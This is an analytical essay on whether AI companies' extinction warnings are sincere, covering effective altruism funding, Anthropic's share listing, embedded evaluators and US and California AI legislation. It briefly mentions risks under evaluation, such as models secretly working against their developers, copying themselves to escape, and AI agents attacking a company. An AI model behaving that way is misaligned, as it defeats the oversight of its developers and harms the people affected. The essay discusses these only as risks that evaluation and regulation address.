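Warnings about AI also come from a movement whose members own part of an AI company. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its listing will send billions of dollars to effective altruism. Anthropic's leaders avoid the label, but the history partly supports Torres. MIRI described everyone at the 2013 meeting, including Amodei, as a member of the effective altruism community, and Tallinn and Moskovitz were among Anthropic's first investors.

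Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. He wants "humanists" to lead the opposition instead. The article appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

The conflict of interest matters even if nobody is dishonest. Effective altruists fund many of the institutes that assess AI companies. If the donors' wealth is largely in Anthropic shares, a researcher at one of those institutes may hesitate to recommend that the government shut Anthropic down.

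This worry differs from the marketing charge and partly conflicts with it. If warnings of extinction raise the value of AI companies, shareholders should want more such warnings. But shareholders would lose heavily if governments acted on the most extreme warnings and banned the product. Someone with shares in Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to prefer grave warnings with moderate remedies. Amodei offers roughly that combination, though his beliefs about China would lead him to it even if he owned no shares.

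Taking money from AI investors has not stopped every institute from opposing AI companies. Tallinn helped finance MIRI and made a fortune from Anthropic, yet MIRI's leaders want a treaty that would end Anthropic's main business. A fairer test than this one example would be to check whether institutes' recommendations vary with how much of their income comes from people with shares in AI companies, but the institutes would first have to publish those figures.

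Most of Torres's essay covers other subjects, such as Bankman-Fried's fraud and the $18.5 million that a leading effective altruist organisation spent on what Torres calls a castle in Oxfordshire. These episodes suggest that rich donors can spoil a movement's judgement, but they are not evidence of whether Anthropic's researchers are afraid of their models.

### Outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei and Altman each promised to admit outside evaluators, and their companies have since let some in.

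Anthropic announced the first within a week. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture was an awkward choice. Anthropic pays for the evaluation, and Accenture already uses Anthropic's programming tool more widely than any other customer, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic acknowledged that a shared fund or a government ought to pay, but said neither arrangement existed yet.

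METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is a more convincing choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. It also set out criteria for an evaluator's independence, including owning no shares in the company it evaluates. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

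OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms of the best-documented arrangements differ a good deal.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays, and nobody has set standards for access or reporting |
| Anthropic | METR | The risks of building Anthropic's models | Anthropic may remove non-public information from reports |
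| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Lasts four months, and Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | Covers one training run in its first phase |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

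Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily made agreements with evaluators, but thinks they fall well short of the access Altman promised. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling a weaker pledge companies had made at the White House and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

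METR's first report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows what even the better terms allow a company to withhold. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the development that worried Amodei most. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers go faster. A company would have reason to withhold such information whether it wanted to slow the race or win it. METR can at least disclose what kind of evidence is missing, so readers know the published evidence is incomplete.

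Admitting evaluators is modest evidence of sincerity, because six outsiders with access to internal documents might find something embarrassing. But a company that cared only about its reputation might accept that risk to look responsible. A company's reaction to a damaging report would be better evidence, especially if the evaluators advised it to delay a profitable model.

### New models and new shareholders

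Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released a new version of Opus, one of its leading models. It also told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", as The Straits Times reported. Critics see this as hypocrisy.

The release of Opus doesn't show whether Amodei's warnings are sincere. He had asked for a slowdown that binds all the leading companies, and had never promised to slow down alone. A company that wants such a slowdown may reasonably keep releasing models until it takes effect, because its competitors would continue even if it stopped. But a company that doesn't care about the risks would also keep releasing models.

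Spending on safety is more revealing, because rivals can't stop a company from raising it, though doing so has drawbacks. Anthropic said in September that safety had received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That is a low share for a company whose chief executive, by Nolan's account, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. It doesn't prove bad faith, since some safety work needs researchers more than computers, and one week may not be typical. If the share stays at 6% now that Amodei has said safety work must catch up, his critics will have a much stronger case.

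Anthropic's plans are also hard to reconcile with Amodei's fears. He called for a slowdown partly because AI was helping to build its successors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making that same process the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Even this plan is consistent with the race argument, which therefore rules out little conduct.

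Better evidence comes from decisions that cost a company money when its rivals are not bound to follow. The Straits Times linked to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a new model after internal safety tests. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the US government unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could drive away other customers too, Nolan reports. This shows that Anthropic will give up revenue on principle, though the principle concerned how people use AI, not whether AI might kill everyone. OpenAI's decision is more relevant to existential risk, but a company might also shelve a faulty model to avoid lawsuits.

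Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in an offering that raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. The founders and staff who own shares became much richer on paper, but that doesn't show they issued the warnings to get rich. Someone who sincerely accepted the race argument would also need enormous sums for computing power. The listing matters more for how Anthropic behaves from now on. Mills expects shareholders to press for better models, which could conflict with promises about safety. But the founders will find it hard to blame those shareholders, because a special class of share leaves the founders largely in control. OpenAI delayed its own listing, which might reflect caution about AI or merely about the stock market.

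On 4 December Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan wrote that recent progress had come more from better algorithms than from more computing power, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation the training took. If he is right, a limit based only on computing power would miss much of the progress it was meant to slow, so regulators would have to measure what models can do. Someone who sincerely wanted a workable limit would publish this, but so might a company that hoped to escape limits on computing power, which are easier to enforce. Once somebody has worked out how to measure capabilities, Anthropic's willingness to accept a limit based on them will show which motive it had.

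## How extinction risk is used in fights over regulation

Critics on the left and the right accuse AI companies of using the fear of extinction for regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules to their own advantage. Even if a warning puts customers off, it can benefit a company by leading to rules that hurt its rivals more. Officials in the Trump administration have also used "doomer" and "effective altruist" as insults for people who want stricter rules.

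### How capture would work

Suppose a law makes every developer pay for safety tests that cost $50 million a year (an invented figure). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $67 billion a year, so it would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on the tests. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. A licence that takes months to obtain has a similar effect, because a small company has to pay its staff while it waits.

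Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up a model, so anyone can download and change it. They can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous or monitor how people use it. A law that required recalls or monitoring would in effect ban open-weight models, however rich the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on computers they control, so they could comply. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) mentions critics who fear that regulation would eliminate open and small models and leave a few companies too important for governments to let fail.

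Capture can also produce weak rules. A company that faces strict laws in several states might help write a lenient federal law that overrides, or preempts, them. This protects the company from the stricter state laws without shutting out competitors.

A company that wanted to keep rivals out would therefore ask for expensive rules that apply to small firms, while one that mainly wanted to be left alone would ask for cheap rules and preemption. It is useful to ask whether a rule would bind the company that asks for it, but even a company that would be bound may be trying to keep rivals out, since a large firm may gladly accept a cost that ruins a smaller one.

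### Altman asks for licences

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Statement on AI Risk was published, Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He wanted developers to allow independent audits and to pass safety tests, for example on whether a model could copy itself and escape. He also said he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects.

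Extinction hardly came up when Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman's reply was mainly about jobs.

The licence would have bound OpenAI, which then had the best model and could most easily have afforded a licence. But OpenAI was less keen on strict rules when legislators were writing them. That June, Time magazine reported that the company had lobbied European officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, a category that carries heavy obligations. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead.

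*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes OpenAI's earlier open advocacy of licensing and how far the politics had moved since, with the federal government actively opposing state rules on frontier AI. OpenAI also moved away from licensing. If it had wanted licences to keep competitors out, it had more reason to ask for them in 2025, when it had many more strong competitors, than in 2023. But it may have seen that nobody in power would grant them.

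### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled. The state could have sued them over catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

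These duties would have fallen on OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and all but Anthropic opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set rules on such risks. Andreessen Horowitz said it opposed the bill to protect start-ups, though few start-ups spend $100 million on training a model. Meta's objection was more specific, because the developer of an open-weight model could have remained responsible for cheap modifications by other people. Musk supported the bill although it would have covered xAI.

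Anthropic at first said it would support the bill only if legislators changed it, above all by limiting the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Two years later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he had had "mixed feelings" because nobody yet knew which safety rules would matter. Anthropic had seen this problem with its own voluntary policy. Amodei thinks that if a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, the ones that matter very little may well take up 95% of the effort, and some of the biggest risks may be left off the list.

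SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, requires much less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting that California count a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency.

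Neither company stood to lose much, because both already published safety frameworks. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's support for the law is therefore weak evidence that it will accept costly rules, or that it is plotting against start-ups, which the law mostly doesn't affect.

### *Policy on the AI Exponential*

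By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. What changed his mind was mainly Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that he considered it proof that AI had become a matter of national strategy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which a US agency has to certify before they carry passengers, and proposes these rules:

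- Qualified outsiders must test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.
- The government may block or reverse a model's release if it finds the risk unacceptable, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism.
- The testers may be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
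- Developers must protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

Amodei describes present models as a threat to public safety, so the case for these rules does not depend on extinction risk. He says that models may eventually, perhaps soon, threaten humanity and need stricter treatment, more like that given to nuclear materials than to aeroplanes.

Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic, but how much it would constrain the company depends on the threshold, which Amodei does not specify. California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, a national law with the same threshold would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

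Amodei also wants tighter controls on the export of advanced chips to China. These would restrict chip makers and Anthropic's Chinese competitors, several of which give their models away, but not Anthropic itself. His reasons are military and political, and he gave them long before Chinese models were serious competition, though a company that wanted to use national security against its rivals would ask for the same controls.

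Amodei himself raises the danger of capture. He cites the East India Company as a business that took on the powers of a state, and doubts that either companies or governments alone can be trusted with AI.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft much weaker than a bill already before the House, and weaker than Anthropic's public statements would suggest.

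In June, Amodei had asked for testers that the government would authorise and inspect. Under the draft, testers could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

In June Amodei had also wanted the government to be able to block a model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court for an order, and the court would not have had to defer to the department or the testers. The judge would have had to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model.

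The draft would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53, which Anthropic had helped to pass. It would have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

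A court hearing protects a developer against political favouritism, and Amodei had asked for such protection in June. In February, the Trump administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, so the company had good reason to want a judge involved. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic fears rules enforced against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce them against everyone. The threat of political favouritism explains the court hearing but not the self-certified testers, who would protect no one from a hostile president.

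### Karpf's objection

The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks every part of the September plan for pacing AI happens to suit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so its rivals would have to change more. Karpf would rather existing agencies act. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

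He is hardest on the embedded evaluators. Banks tolerate the supervisors on whom Amodei modelled them, Karpf replies, only because governments insist on it and can impose huge fines. Then there is pay. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, they will sooner or later apply to join the company they are evaluating, and if they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved its accounts until the fraud came out. (Accenture, which Anthropic named as an evaluator that same month, began as Arthur Andersen's consulting arm, though it had broken away before the scandal.)

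Amodei asked for compulsory, government-approved testing in June and for compulsory audits again in November, so Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. But Karpf's article, published a month before the draft bill, warned about exactly the arrangement the bill contained, in which testers certify themselves and there are no public standards. After Enron, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors. The June proposal allowed for such a board, but the draft bill did not.

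### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had backed exemptions for smaller companies, and SB 53's revenue threshold supports that claim.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks told AI companies to slow down if they wanted to. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he wrote, in a post that the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quotes. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, and to replace product liability with an approval process. He also thought they had selfish reasons for caution, because a company whose model causes a disastrous cyberattack will face enormous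 claims, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably.

That week, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* made the related complaint that none of the executives calling for restraint had named a model that would be delayed as a result.

The dare is partly fair, because each company can spend more on safety or delay a model without anyone's consent, but it doesn't rebut the race argument. Sacks has a stronger point about the cartel. Companies that agree to limit how fast they improve their products are restricting competition, whatever their motives, which is a good reason for a government to set the limit instead.

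Liability can't replace rules for the worst cases. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so liability gives it no reason to prevent damage beyond that amount, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Sacks has a point about smaller disasters, and a strict liability law would cost the large companies more than most of the rules they have asked for.

### "Doomer" and "effective altruist" as insults

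Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of the companies' motives well before the calls for a slowdown. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent. On 14 September 2026 he said it felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and compared their requests to a Trojan horse. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he named no company and did not explain what the companies hoped to gain. Vance also said that AI carried obvious risks and that the government wanted to "regulate smartly".

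Other conservatives broadened the accusation. The commentator Mollie Hemingway, quoted in LaChance (2026), thought that the people behind the AI "hysteria" wanted regulatory capture so that they could use it for censorship and control after Trump leaves office. Trump went further and denied the danger altogether, telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax."

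An X account belonging to the War Department's technology office posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Mathur, writing in a London student newspaper, quotes another post from a War Department account, which showed Trump with a raised fist and promised that the United States would "NEVER" be an effective altruist country. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) treats the posts as part of an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went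 from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Sacks calls the organisations linked to effective altruism that want tougher rules the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

The label had some basis, since effective altruists funded much of the research and campaigning on AI risk. But the Free Beacon called Amodei "the effective altruist," and Scribner points out that he has never identified as one. The insult also lets people avoid discussing the danger. Most of the people who called for a slowdown that month did so because AI agents had attacked a real company, and a person can worry about that without any view on charity or the far future.

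Forlini thinks the administration wanted to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation. If so, there was little sign that it worked. In a Politico poll she cites, 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Hostility to AI also seemed to have grown since the posts began, though the news that month would have frightened people anyway.

In the same few weeks that effective altruists were accused of sabotaging the AI industry, the left accused them of serving it. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

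The administration's policy was less hostile to safety rules than its slogans were. On 29 September it announced an executive order on superintelligence and an agreement with the industry, and Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A few days later he compared the excitement over AI and the attempts to regulate it to the official response to COVID-19 (Vedomosti, 2026, *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19*). But by December the White House had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors.

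### Campaign groups

AI money also went into elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It says it wants one national set of rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration authorities and was co-founded by one of the group's donors. The group may have focused on immigration because few voters have heard of effective altruism.

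Anthropic paid for the other side. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

Brockman's position is unclear. His donations helped fight the legislator who wrote a state safety law, and in December 2026 he and Altman publicly called for standards to keep people in control of AI. Someone who wants federal rules but no state rules could consistently do both, but while no federal rules exist, defeating the state ones leaves his company with fewer rules to follow.

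### Three proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the year's first serious federal bill, the Great American AI Act. It was broader than the bills that followed. Its most disputed feature was a three-year preemption of state laws, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to ArcaMax, its safety duties applied only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small companies would have been exempt from them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists other provisions, including one that would have made companies disclose mass layoffs caused by AI.

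Industry, civil society and labour groups each opposed parts of the draft bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it was worse than nothing as written because it would override so many state laws. On 23 July the two sponsors introduced only the core of the bill, on the oversight of frontier models, as the FRONTIER Act, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. This did put catastrophic risks ahead of job loss, a present harm, but the wide opposition to the full draft explains that at least as well as fear of extinction does.

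*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals under consideration by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government could stop one | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | By blocking a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
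| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | By refusing approval, which every advanced model would need before release | A full licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking a model that fails government standards | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for what models do unintentionally |

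None of these mechanisms depends on a belief that AI could cause extinction. A regulator could block a model because it helps criminals break into hospitals. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the fear of losing control of AI, because it would let the regulator require meaningful human oversight and, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. Its liability rule also covers more ordinary damage, such as that from a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Unfair hiring software and deepfakes are largely left to other laws.

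Karpf's worry about captured auditors applies most to the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, which rely on independent organisations, and least to the SAFE AI Act, under which the government would do the testing itself. The MONITOR Act resembles what Altman asked for in 2023 and rejected in 2025, and it could keep out small rivals if Congress set the threshold too low. The SAFE AI Act has the more practical flaw of delay. The Commerce Secretary could halt a model in an emergency almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, and Amodei fears disasters within 6 to 12 months.

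### Capture or ordinary self-interest

On 2 December two Axios journalists wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were begging for limits because they trusted neither themselves nor each other. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted them and suggested the companies might only want rules that protect their lead and keep newcomers out.

The record doesn't fit well with the suspicion that large AI companies want costly rules to keep others out. Most of them fought SB 1047, which would have imposed such rules on them and a few future rivals. The laws and drafts that Anthropic supported mostly exempt small developers. A simpler explanation for most of what OpenAI did is that companies support regulation in general, because doing so makes them look responsible, but oppose the particular rules that would cost them money. If that is right, talk of extinction influences the law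 less than critics fear, because the companies that warn of it also lobby against strong remedies.

Anthropic's behaviour is harder to explain. It eventually accepted SB 1047, supported state laws that others resisted and paid for a campaign in favour of regulation. Karpf's explanation is that it likes rules that require every company to do what Anthropic already does. That fits all of this, but so does a belief at Anthropic that its practices make AI safer. Neither explanation fits the draft bill very well. The bill looks more like the work of a company that wants to avoid strict regulation. If Congress had passed it, the largest developers would have gained a weak law that blocked stronger state laws.

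The companies' lobbying over the SAFE AI Act may be better evidence of their motives than the record so far, depending on which kind of limit they seek. A cap on how fast each developer may improve its models would favor whoever is ahead by keeping the companies in their present order, while a cap on how capable any model may be would let the others catch up. If Anthropic or OpenAI lobbied for the capability cap while in the lead, neither regulatory capture nor a dislike of expensive rules would explain it.
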